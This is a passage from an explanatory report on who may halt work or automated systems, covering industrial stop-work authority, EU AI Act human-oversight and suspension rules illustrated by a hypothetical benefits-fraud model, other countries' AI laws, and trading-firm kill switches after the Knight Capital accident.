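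| Andon cord | The worker at the station | A team leader comes, and the line stops if the problem is not solved in time | The team leader, once the problem is solved |
| Steelworkers' guide | Any employee for a job, a supervisor for a whole operation | The job stops | The employee, the union and the employer together |

### How often workers step in

Many workers have formal stop-work authority, but they often do not intervene when they see something unsafe. In 2010 the RAD Group, a training and consulting firm in this field, surveyed more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries, and its staff reported the results in *A Study of Safety Intervention* (EHS Today, 2011). Of the respondents, 97% said their company had a policy allowing them to stop unsafe work, but they intervened in only 39% of the unsafe acts and conditions they saw.

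The interventions failed to stop the unsafe behaviour 20.7% of the time, and people later went back to it 52% of the time. Out of 100 unsafe acts, employees would challenge 39 and stop about 31. If the 52% applies to those 31, about 15 would stop for good.

The most common reason survey respondents gave for usually keeping quiet, at 24.6%, was that the other person would become defensive or angry, while 19.8% thought that speaking up would make no difference. The first worry had some basis, since respondents reported defensive reactions to 27% of interventions and angry ones to 16%. Employees also tended to misjudge why others act unsafely. Most (82%) said it was usually to avoid extra effort, but only 8% gave that explanation for their own unsafe acts, and 58.7% said they usually had not realised the act was unsafe.

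The firm, which sells training and so has a commercial interest in the finding, concluded that employees need to learn how to intervene more effectively. The figures also depend on what people remembered and were willing to report. Much of the survey was about speaking to a colleague who was doing something unsafe, which is different from halting an operation against a manager's wishes, so the 39% does not measure how often workers use formal stop-work authority.

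*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reports findings from focus groups that Weber and colleagues (2018) ran on what helps or hinders people who want to stop work. Fear of other people's reactions held workers back, as did disagreement about the risk and doubts about their own credibility. Experience and job security also mattered. Support from managers and teammates made stopping easier, and a written policy helped because workers could give it as their reason.

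Havinga and colleagues then watched people at work at a water utility, where one of the researchers spent three months. The paper draws mainly on days spent with six maintenance crews that repaired leaks and burst pipes. The researchers counted a job as a stop if the crew did not finish it as assigned, or considered not finishing it.

By this definition, crews often stopped work. Operators working alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs, and more than half of the days observed included at least one stopped job. Crews passed a job on because another crew had better tools or more people, or because the job would outlast the shift. In one case, an operator saw that a job lay inside a rail corridor and called for a rail observer before starting.

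The operators saw these as decisions about how best to get the job done, not as safety decisions, and nobody asked them to justify handing a job over. The dispatchers expected some jobs to come back, partly because members of the public reported the faults and often described them badly.

Crews were more reluctant to stop when a handover would make things worse. They did not like to leave an open hole in the street or customers without water. If a job was urgent and no other crew was available, they carried on.

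Safety checklists had less influence than their wording suggests. The company expected crews to cancel a job if they could not meet a requirement, unless they had special permission to continue. All but one of the crews said some item on that day's checklists was impossible to meet. They carried on anyway, because the next crew would have faced the same problem. The researchers saw only one job stop over a checklist requirement, the one in the rail corridor, and the operator there had not opened the checklist before calling. Stopping that job had a purpose because a rail observer could make it safer.

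The study covered one organisation, and its broad definition of a stop includes many decisions that had little to do with danger. Still, it helps explain why the RAD survey found so much silence. The utility's operators handed their own jobs back to dispatchers who expected it, whereas many of the RAD respondents would have had to tell a colleague to stop and risk an argument. Havinga and colleagues suggested giving workers other ways to complete a job, and doubted that assertiveness training or another policy could replace this.

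### When workers have the authority but do not use it

On 20 September 2022, a cloud of naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to petrol, caught fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killing two employees, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. The refinery's written procedures gave all employees and contractors the right and responsibility to stop unsafe work, and some operating procedures allowed qualified operators to shut down a unit. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) explains how the accident happened despite these powers.

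That morning, an operator working outdoors warned over the radio that a pipe was being battered and said, "Somebody needs to make a call out here ASAP." About 25 minutes later, a small fitting broke off and naphtha leaked. Staff then shut down the affected unit, but the rest of the refinery kept running and the disturbance spread.

By evening the control room had been overwhelmed for hours. Its systems recorded 3,712 alarms in 12 hours, or about 52 every ten minutes. According to the CSB, a person can effectively handle no more than about ten in that time. A night-shift operator opened a valve that sent naphtha into a tower, not knowing that the day shift had closed the tower's outlet. The naphtha overflowed into a drum that normally held fuel gas.

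One control-room operator later told investigators that the situation had seemed like a "normal upset". The refinery coordinator ordered a shutdown at 6:27 p.m., about 18 minutes after the overflow began. By then the Morrisseys were among the workers trying to empty the drum. They released naphtha onto the ground, perhaps thinking it was a water-based solution, and the vapour ignited at 6:46.

The CSB listed the failure to shut down or stabilise the plant earlier, through stop-work authority or other means, as one of the contributing causes. The main problem on the night shift was that operators did not understand how dangerous the situation had become. Fear of punishment does not seem to explain the failure, because some operators told investigators they felt able to stop work and several had done so before. The CSB called stop-work authority a "last resort". It recommended automatic safeguards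 against overfilling and a clearer stop-work policy with regular training.

At other sites, fear of reprisals was part of the problem. In November 2012 an explosion killed workers on a platform at West Delta Block 32 in the Gulf of Mexico. A federal panel found that just before welding began, a worker had asked others whether they smelled gas. It found no evidence that anyone replied, and nobody used stop-work authority. Several employees told the panel they worried that complaining would get them sent home. Engler (2017) cited the case in *Position Statement on CSB Notation Item 2018-02* as a reason for stronger protection from reprisals. Engler was then a CSB member speaking in a personal capacity, and later co-wrote the Steelworkers' guide.

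BSEE adopted its stop-work rule after the platform exploded, but the rule would not have solved this problem because it promises freedom from reprisal without giving a sacked worker a clear way to seek redress. The US House of Representatives passed a bill to protect offshore whistleblowers in July 2010, by 315 votes to 93, but it made no progress in the Senate. The CSB later recommended that offshore workers elect representatives who could issue enforceable stop-work orders and call in the regulator if a dispute continued. By 2017 BSEE had rejected the recommendation, partly because it believed it probably lacked the legal power.

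Engler also described how a reporting scheme can fail even when workers take part. The Deepwater Horizon's owner required each worker to submit a card every day describing good or bad safety practice. Some crew members hesitated to report honestly because they feared discipline. The daily quota produced many pointless cards, which made serious concerns harder to find.

Surveys at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a similar reluctance to stop work. A fire broke out there in August 2012 after the refinery kept a leaking unit running. *Chevron Management Failures Led to Massive August 2012 Explosion in Richmond*, in the East Bay Express, reports that the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) criticised management for encouraging this.

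Stop-work authority can also exclude the workers in danger. In 2007 a fire killed five contract painters inside a tunnel at a hydroelectric plant in Colorado. The contract allowed the plant owner's employees to stop unsafe work, but it did not give the painting crew that authority.

These cases show that workers may not see the danger, may be afraid to act, or may lack authority over the work in front of them. They are not evidence of how often stop-work authority fails, because the CSB investigates serious accidents and its files contain few occasions when someone stopped work and no accident followed.

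### Does stop-work authority shift blame to workers?

In 1999, a fire at the Tosco refinery in California killed four workers who were replacing pipe on a tower while the unit was still running. Management said that workers had the authority to stop the job and should have done so. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) replied that good planning would have been more effective. Once a job is under way, workers who stop it may have to contradict a supervisor, and the company may have to pay for idle contractors and equipment.

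The United Steelworkers say employers often describe stop-work authority as a worker's "responsibility" or "obligation" as well as a right. After an accident, the employer can then argue that the workers failed in their duty. Safety researcher Nancy Leveson has criticised companies that tell operators to intervene if something goes wrong without specifying when to do so or giving them the information they need to decide. In her view, such policies help assign blame after an accident but do little for safety.

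The offshore rule is open to the same objection because it gives workers "the responsibility and authority" to stop work. In its Deepwater Horizon report, the CSB warned that this responsibility could lead workers to ignore a hazard, since someone who never noticed it is harder to blame. It pointed to Britain, where the law gives offshore safety representatives powers but no duty to use them, and to Norway, where a safety representative is not liable for losses from halting work. But in its Toledo report, the CSB urged companies to make sure employees understand that they are expected to use the authority, and an employer could easily use that expectation to blame workers who don't stop work.

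The union wants workers to keep the power to stop work, but it wants both contracts and written procedures to prohibit employers from blaming workers who fail to use it. It advises negotiators to avoid wording that makes stopping work an obligation. It also treats stop-work authority as a backstop for when better methods, such as removing the hazard, have failed.

A clear right to stop work, with protection from reprisals, would give a nervous employee much of the cover that a duty might, since Weber and colleagues found that workers could already cite a stop-work policy as their reason. A duty would let the employee say that the rules left no choice, but it would also let the employer blame an employee who failed to stop work.

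### Limits of the comparison with automated decisions

Stop-work authority depends partly on industrial jobs needing workers. When a welding crew stops work, the welding stops too, but an automated system whose reviewers check only a sample of its decisions would keep making decisions if the reviewers stopped.

The offshore definition of danger would also exclude most administrative harm. A family that wrongly loses its benefits may fall behind on the rent, but that is rarely an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so caseworkers at a benefits agency that copied the wording could hardly ever use the power. Caseworkers also have less personal reason to act than a welder who smells gas, because the claimant bears the loss from a wrong refusal.

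Stopping was easy at the water utility because a crew without the right tools could hand the job to one that had them. Handing over a doubtful file would do little about a systematic error, because the caseworker's colleague uses the same software. The caseworker's situation is closer to that of crews who found impossible items on the utility's checklists and ignored them because the next crew would have had the same difficulty.

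The biggest difference is that someone who smells gas or sees a trench wall cracking can recognise the danger from that one observation, while people reviewing benefit decisions usually have to pool their results to tell whether an error is widespread. A wrong decision looks much the same whether it is an isolated mistake or one of hundreds with the same cause.

Industrial workers also have difficulty recognising danger when the signs are spread among several people. At Toledo, the day shift had closed the outlet valve, the control room had the alarms, and the workers outside were draining a drum without knowing what was in it. After a gas-well fire killed five workers in Oklahoma in 2018, the CSB concluded that stop-work programmes are prone to fail at correcting broader process hazards. A faulty decision rule is a hazard of that kind, and a caseworker who overrides three refusals in a week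 could easily mistake them for routine errors.

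## What do the EU AI Act and other laws say about who may stop a system?

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides the power to stop an AI system among the person who oversees it, the organisation that uses it, the company that supplied it, and a public authority. The Act clearly allows the overseer to reject a single output, but it is unclear whether that person may also suspend the system.

Most of the Act's provisions on stopping a system apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, policing and deciding who gets public benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Many automated decision systems fall outside the Act because it does not count software that only applies human-written rules as AI.

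### When the rules apply

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The Council of the European Union (2026) attributed the delay to late technical standards and guidance, and to member states being slow to set up the responsible authorities.

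A system that enters use before the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A benefits agency that starts using a model in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design therefore has no obligation under the Act to suspend it until August 2030. A major repair might count as a significant change and bring the rules in sooner, which gives the agency a reason to delay the repair.

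Public authorities' powers under the EU AI Act took effect before the duties they are meant to enforce. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, the procedure for systems that present a risk has applied since 2 August 2026. But the article that classifies systems as high-risk and the requirements for those systems do not apply until December 2027, so until then an authority has few requirements under the Act to enforce against a benefits model. In the meantime, data protection authorities can ban unlawful processing of personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

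### One case under the Act

Suppose all of these rules apply, and an agency in an EU country uses a supplier's model to flag benefit claims that may be fraudulent. A flag stops payment until a caseworker checks the claim. One caseworker notices that the model keeps flagging separated parents who share custody. Their children appear in the records at two addresses, and the model has learned to associate this with an undeclared partner. The caseworker clears nine such flags in a month.

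These are the main provisions, in the order in which they would come into play:

| Provision | Who acts | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(d) | The overseer, using means the provider must supply | A doubtful output | Rejects one output |
| Article 14(4)(e) | The overseer, using means the provider must supply | Not specified | Interrupts the system |
| Article 26(5) | The deployer | Reason to consider that normal use may present a risk | Suspends the deployer's own use |
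| Article 20(1) | The provider | Reason to consider that the system breaches the Act | Corrects, disables, withdraws or recalls the system |
| Article 79 | The national authority | A system that presents a risk and breaches the Act | Orders correction, withdrawal or recall |
| Article 82 | The national authority | A high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk | Orders measures to remove the risk |

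The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of that article of the amended EU AI Act, requires the provider to supply the system so that overseers can decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, or can disregard, override or reverse its output. The caseworker can therefore simply clear each of the nine flags, and the parent is paid.

Overseers must also be able to monitor the system's operation and detect anomalies. A caseworker who sees 50 claims a week can hardly do that alone, so the supplier might have to provide, for example, a count of overrides by type of claim. The Act does not specify this, and it qualifies all the abilities in Article 14(4) with "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves the supplier considerable discretion.

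### Does the stop button reach the whole agency?

Under Article 14(4)(e), overseers must also be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". If the supplier puts such a button on the caseworker's screen, it might halt the model only for that caseworker's claims, or for the whole agency.

The narrower reading relies on the surrounding text. Every item in Article 14(4) describes what individual overseers must be able to do, and the item just before the one on the stop button is about particular situations. Article 26(5) gives the deployer the duty to suspend use of the system, which would be odd if any of a hundred caseworkers could already do it alone. Giving each caseworker a switch for the entire caseload would also be hard to call proportionate, since one mistaken press could stall thousands of claims.

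On the wider reading, the button stops the system for every caseworker. A caseworker can already decline to use the model in any particular situation, so a button that affected only their own cases would be almost redundant in a system that only issues decisions. Item (e) also refers to interrupting "the system", whereas item (d) deals with its output. Recital 73, part of the Act's preamble, describes an overseer who can stop the system "if it does not perform as intended". Under Article 14(2), oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a button that left the model flagging separated parents for other caseworkers would do little for that purpose.

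A third reading fits both sets of arguments. The supplier must build a way to halt the whole system, and the agency must give it to someone assigned to oversight, but that person need not be the caseworker. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources to implement the oversight measures. The agency could therefore have caseworkers oversee single claims and a duty manager oversee the system. This seems the most plausible interpretation, though it leaves the caseworker dependent on the manager to stop the system. No court has yet had to choose between these readings, because Article 14 does not yet apply.

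### What is a safe state for a system that only issues decisions?

The stop procedure must allow the system to "come to a halt in a safe state". For a robot arm, this might mean stopping with nothing in its grip. Perez found that the Act neither defines a safe state nor explains how to reach one, and the phrase is particularly hard to apply to a benefits model.

Suppose the model goes through 2,000 claims overnight, and someone stops it after it has processed 1,200 and flagged 60 of them. The agency must decide what happens to the 60 flagged claims and the 800 that the model has not reached. It has three options:

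- It can hold all 860 payments. This protects the budget, but 860 households wait for money.
- It can pay all 860. The households get their money, and some of them will not have been entitled to it.
- It can have caseworkers check all 860. Twenty caseworkers who each check 10 claims a day would need more than four days, even if they did nothing else.

If nobody has planned for a stop, the agency holds payments by default, because unapproved claims stay in the queue. Yet the purpose stated in Article 14(2) favours paying, since it covers people's health, safety and fundamental rights but not the agency's budget. If the agency does pay, it may later demand the money back from families who have spent it.

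The supplier is responsible for designing the stop procedure, but only the agency can decide to pay unchecked claims. Article 14(3) of the EU AI Act allows the supplier to identify oversight measures for the agency, as deployer, to carry out. The two could therefore agree on a fallback before the agency starts using the model, though the Act does not require them to.

The agency also has to find the parents whose payments the model stopped last month. Article 26(6) should help, because it requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control those logs.

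### What authority must the agency give its overseers?

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the agency deploying a system to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", along with the necessary support. The Act does not specify what the authority is for.

The rule could require overseers to have authority to use every measure that the supplier has built for them, or, on a more lenient interpretation, only authority to clear flags. The more demanding interpretation makes better sense, because a stop function that nobody may use does not enable anyone to interrupt the system. On that interpretation, an agency whose model has a stop function would break the rule if none of its overseers had permission to use it.

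Even so, the Act does not entitle the caseworker to suspend the model on their own judgement. The agency decides who may do so in its internal rules. It could let any caseworker suspend the model, much like the offshore stop-work rule, or reserve the decision for a director.

### When must the agency suspend?

Article 26(5) is the strongest provision because it makes suspension compulsory. A deployer must suspend use of a system if it has "reason to consider" that the system may present a risk when used according to its instructions. It must also inform the supplier or distributor and the national authority without undue delay.

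This is a low threshold, since the agency does not need proof of a fault or a statistical alarm such as Wald's. The Act takes its definition of risk from EU product safety law, where it means a potential for harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable given the product's purpose, and the Act adds risks to fundamental rights. A few scattered mistakes would probably not qualify, but a model that repeatedly stops payments to separated parents because of their custody arrangements probably would.

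Article 26(5) also makes no allowance for the cost of suspension, except perhaps in the words "reasonable and acceptable". An agency with an expensive fallback therefore could not use the earlier cost comparison to justify keeping a faulty system running.

The duty falls on the agency, but the Act does not specify when an organisation has "reason to consider" something. The caseworker who cleared nine flags has such a reason. The agency may already be in breach if the caseworker's knowledge counts as its own, even if no manager has heard of the problem. If only managers' knowledge counts, an agency could avoid the duty by never asking its caseworkers what they see. Counting caseworkers' knowledge fits the Act's purpose better and would give agencies a reason to set up a working escalation channel. Article 26 does not require one, although the Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people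 who report breaches.

Perez identified another weakness in that the agency must monitor the system against instructions written by the supplier. The duty covers risks that remain when the agency follows those instructions, but it gives the agency no independent way to find those risks. If the instructions never mention family structure, nobody may think to compare error rates for separated parents.

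It is also unclear whether a partial suspension would be enough. Article 26(5) refers to suspending "the use of that system", which could mean all use. The agency could argue that only flagging parents with shared custody presents a risk, and that suspending this use removes the risk. That argument works only if the agency can reliably separate these parents' claims from the rest.

### What the supplier and the authorities must do

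If ten other agencies use the same model, they go on flagging separated parents until the supplier or an authority acts.

Under Article 20(1), a supplier that has reason to consider that the system does not conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform the other deployers where applicable. Unlike the agency's trigger, this one depends on a breach of the Act rather than on a risk, and the supplier might argue that there is no breach. Suppose separated parents make 4% of claims, and the model is wrong on 30% of those claims but only 2% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 0.04 × 30% + 0.96 × 2%, or about 3.1%. If the technical documentation gives an error rate below 4%, the model meets its stated accuracy despite being wrong on almost a third of separated parents' claims. The supplier's argument might fail because the Act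 has other requirements, including some on biased data, but it could still cause delay. Article 20(2) partly addresses this problem by requiring a supplier that learns of a risk to investigate the causes with the deployer that reported it.

The agency can also replace the supplier as the legal provider if it substantially modifies the model, perhaps by retraining it on the agency's own claims. The original supplier then owes the agency cooperation and technical access, but no longer has the provider's duty to correct the system. Perez pointed out that this can shift the duty to act to the party less able to stop the system.

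A national market surveillance authority can also stop a system. According to the European Commission's official summary, *Article 79*, the authority evaluates a system that appears to present a risk, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups. If the system breaches the Act, the authority orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the operator does not do enough, the authority must itself restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the system. Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous, so it would matter if the supplier won the argument about its 3.1% error rate.

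Perez observed that no public authority may use the stop function in Article 14. An authority can still halt a running system indirectly through a recall, which the Act defines to include disabling a system that deployers already have. According to Perez, the Act does not require anyone involved to confirm that the system has stopped.

The 2026 amendments made the EU's AI Office solely responsible for supervising suppliers that build a system on their own general-purpose model, with some exceptions. If the benefits model was built this way, the national authority still supervises the agency but has to refer the supplier to the AI Office. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

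Equality bodies and claimants can only prompt these authorities to act. Bodies that protect fundamental rights may obtain documents about the model through the national authority, which must also consult them before it uses Article 82. A separated parent may complain to the authority, but according to Perez, the authority only has to take the complaint into account.

### Who decides on resumption?

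The Act has no rule on who may put a suspended system back into use or what evidence they need, even after the supplier sends a corrected version. Perez found the same omission in every other instrument in a survey of AI rules.

If the agency had suspended the system itself, it would also decide whether to restart it. It could accept the supplier's assurance, or first test the corrected version on old claims from separated parents. It would not have to consult the caseworker who found the problem or record its reasons. The US offshore rule is stricter because it requires a named person to make the decision and a written record of it.

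If an authority ordered the suspension, the agency would presumably have to satisfy that authority before resuming. But a direct order is the last step in the sequence, and most suspensions would probably end without one.

### Guidelines and standards

The Commission could settle several of these questions in guidelines. Under the 2026 amendments, its guidelines on high-risk systems must cover Article 26 as well as the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, so they should deal with both the duty to suspend and the stop function. The amendments set no deadline for this part.

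The draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 address which systems count as high-risk rather than who may stop one. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reported that there was no date for a final version. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, under the drafts, having a person review the outputs does not take a system out of the high-risk category. An agency therefore cannot avoid the duty to suspend by pointing out that caseworkers check every flag.

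Technical standards will probably influence practice more than the guidelines, because suppliers and auditors work from the standards. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) described European and international oversight standards that were then in development, and contrasted two ways of checking compliance. An auditor with a checklist might only confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have had training. An empirical test would measure whether overseers notice errors and intervene while supervising the system for a time.

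In the benefits case, the agency would probably pass a checklist review. In an empirical test, evaluators could add wrongly flagged separated parents to the caseload and measure how long it took for someone to suspend the model, if anyone did. Langer and colleagues acknowledged that such tests are expensive and that results from one workplace may not apply to another. They also warned that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

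### Laws elsewhere

Few other laws on AI address stopping. Perez examined forty instruments from several jurisdictions, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own policies. Only seven contain a binding stop requirement, which might be a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a duty to build in the means to stop. Only three of the seven target a system in operation: the EU AI Act, a Korean law on digital services and Vietnam's AI law. The other four, from China, Korea and California, target a service or its use.

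The proportion depends partly on how Perez counted. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. If they were counted as one law, the proportion would be seven out of 28. Perez also left out laws that regulate an activity rather than the AI used in it, so general administrative law may provide powers to stop a benefits agency's system that the survey does not cover.

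Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization gives the most direct power to halt a system. The head of any central government agency may request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the developer, provider or user must comply unless there is good cause not to. Like the offshore rule, this would not help the separated parents. The government can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so it might request a shutdown that a company has no means of carrying out. Perez doubted that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the central government and no institution is dedicated to using it.

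A second Korean law, in force since January 2026, applies in more situations, but its procedure is slower. If an investigation finds that a company has broken the law, for example by failing to assign people to oversee a high-impact system, the science minister may order the company to stop or correct the violation.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly repair the system, suspend it temporarily or recall it. Deployers must record the incident, report it and help with the repair. State agencies may require a suspension, recall or reassessment when necessary, even if the company has not first failed to act. The incident provision does not require deployers to suspend their own use. In the benefits case, a Vietnamese agency would report the problem but could keep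 using the model until the supplier or the state acted, whereas an EU agency would have to suspend use immediately.

Vietnam handles older systems better than the EU does. It gives them 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, but the state may have them suspended or shut down during that time if it determines that they risk causing serious harm. The EU's exemption for older systems has no comparable safeguard.

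Many laws instead let people challenge the decisions made about them. From January 2027, for example, Colorado will let consumers request human review of an adverse decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". Perez considered this the right design for someone refused a loan, who wants a new decision rather than an end to the model. But a successful review only overrides that person's decision and does not suspend the system.

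Perez found no US law specific to AI that provides a way to stop a running system. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order shutdowns, but it covers large AI developers rather than benefits agencies and had not become law by October.

A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, sets minimum practices for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, including testing, monitoring and human oversight. The memorandum, which is not among Perez's forty instruments, requires agencies to discontinue systems that do not comply. This requirement applies when an agency fails to follow the practices, so a system that complies on paper could keep making the same error. An agency's chief AI officer, who is also responsible for promoting the agency's use of AI, may waive a practice in writing on the ground that following it would increase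 risks overall or seriously impede critical operations. The memorandum does not bind state governments, which run unemployment insurance and many other benefit programmes.

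## How do trading firms halt their own algorithms?

Banks and brokers use algorithms to decide when and where to buy and sell shares, often by splitting one large order into thousands of small ones. Financial regulators in the US and the EU required these firms to control their algorithms years before the EU AI Act introduced its stop function. A trading firm also has a strong reason to stop a faulty algorithm, because it usually pays for its errors. Two large firms still stopped their algorithms too late, one in 2012 and the other in 2022.

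### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, the program that sends orders to exchanges, mistakenly bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying them.

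The New York Stock Exchange was launching a programme for small investors' orders that day, and Knight had written new code for it. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July, Knight copied the new code in stages to the router's eight servers. A technician missed one, and Knight did not have anyone check the work.

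Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. When flagged orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg started and kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' orders.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not mean to buy and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions, though some of the loss may have come after the 45 minutes, as Knight got rid of them.

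### Why nobody acted on the 97 e-mails

Before the market opened at 9:30 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 e-mails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". The e-mails began at about 8:01, in response to orders Knight had received for early trading. Nobody acted on them or used them to diagnose the fault afterwards.

Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The wording may also have been misleading, since a reader could take "disabled" as the correct status for a function Knight had retired nine years earlier.

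The SEC concluded that including these messages in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) warns against this kind of hindsight, quoting the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's argument that listing what people could have done does not explain what they did. That is a fair defence of the recipients, who had little reason to single out these e-mails, but a weaker defence of the firm, which had chosen which messages would count as alerts.

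### Repairing the router while it traded

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. If the unwanted positions grew at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million within the first second.

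The monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from.

Knight's technology team tried to find and repair the fault while the router went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This rollback, often a sensible response to a faulty update, restored an earlier version that contained the fault, so incoming orders activated Power Peg on those servers too.

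Knight had no procedure for halting the router, and its technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The SEC described this lack of guidance as the problem, rather than a manager's refusal to stop. Disconnecting the router would not have required knowing what caused the fault, and each minute spent searching for the cause cost Knight about $10 million on average.

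One of Knight's trading groups already had certain strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit. Knight had also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after staff left test data in a system that then used it to quote prices in the live market. Knight corrected that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

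### The US market access rule

The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to set credit and capital limits in advance. They must also have automatic controls that block orders before they reach the market if the orders would exceed those limits or look erroneous or duplicated. The rule does not mention a kill switch or name anyone who may halt trading.

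The broker must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control". This matters because customers who send their own orders through a broker's connection to the exchange might want to loosen the limits. According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), generally only the broker providing access may adjust the controls in real time, even if the customer is an affiliated firm. A broker may use an exchange's software as long as the broker controls it. A narrow exception lets a broker assign some regulatory checks by contract to a customer that is also a registered broker, but the first broker remains responsible.

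The rule keeps the power to stop orders inside the brokerage firm but lets the firm decide who uses it. The firm must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the accident. Because of a drafting error, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule.

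The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule. Knight's trading loss was about 38 times that amount. According to KSL's *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch*, the firm's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, and a rival, Getco, helped bail it out.

### The EU's kill functionality

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. This makes a partial suspension possible, because the firm can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest in place.

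Cancelling orders does not stop an algorithm from sending new ones. At Knight Capital, cancelling orders would have achieved little unless someone also disconnected the router. The regulation therefore requires separate arrangements for shutting down the algorithm or the whole trading system.

Several people share responsibility for stopping and restarting:

| Who | Power or duty |
|---|---|
| The trader in charge of the algorithm | Monitors it in real time and takes remedial action when necessary |
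| Risk control staff who are independent of the trader | Monitor the same trading, take remedial action and can challenge the trader |
| Compliance staff | Have direct access to the kill functionality, or contact at all times with someone who has it |
| A designated staff member | Turns a system back on after it has disabled itself for repeating a strategy too many times |

The firm decides who holds the kill functionality and must have a policy on its use. Compliance officers, who check that trading follows the rules, are the closest equivalent here to caseworkers in a benefits agency. If they cannot stop the trading themselves, the law guarantees them a way to escalate to someone who can, though that person need not agree with them. Risk and compliance staff must have enough authority to "challenge" traders over disorderly or suspicious trading, but not necessarily to overrule them.

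The regulation also requires the firm to check once a year that its trading systems and controls, including the kill functionality, can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. This test must not affect live trading. The firm must also review and test its business continuity arrangements every year, including those for shutting down an algorithm. It must periodically test its emergency contact procedures, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in time, even outside trading hours. Monitoring systems must produce alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them.

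Exchanges provide a second way to stop a firm's trading. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), an exchange can cancel a firm's unexecuted orders if the firm requests it and is technically unable to cancel them itself, if there are erroneous duplicate orders, or if the exchange or a regulator has ordered a suspension. *SEC* (2012), a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, said new circuit breakers on US exchanges helped limit the damage from the Knight accident by automatically halting trading in individual stocks with large price swings.

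In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) published the most recent EU guidance on algorithmic trading, a briefing for national regulators. It covers pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing, and touches on AI. The briefing is not binding, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, so it did not change the kill functionality requirement. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys says Britain kept its own version of that requirement after leaving the EU.

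### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

ESMA's briefing drew on a 2024 review of firms' controls. Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* describes that review as a response to a sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022. The fall coincided with an error at Citigroup's London trading business on 2 May, a public holiday in Britain.

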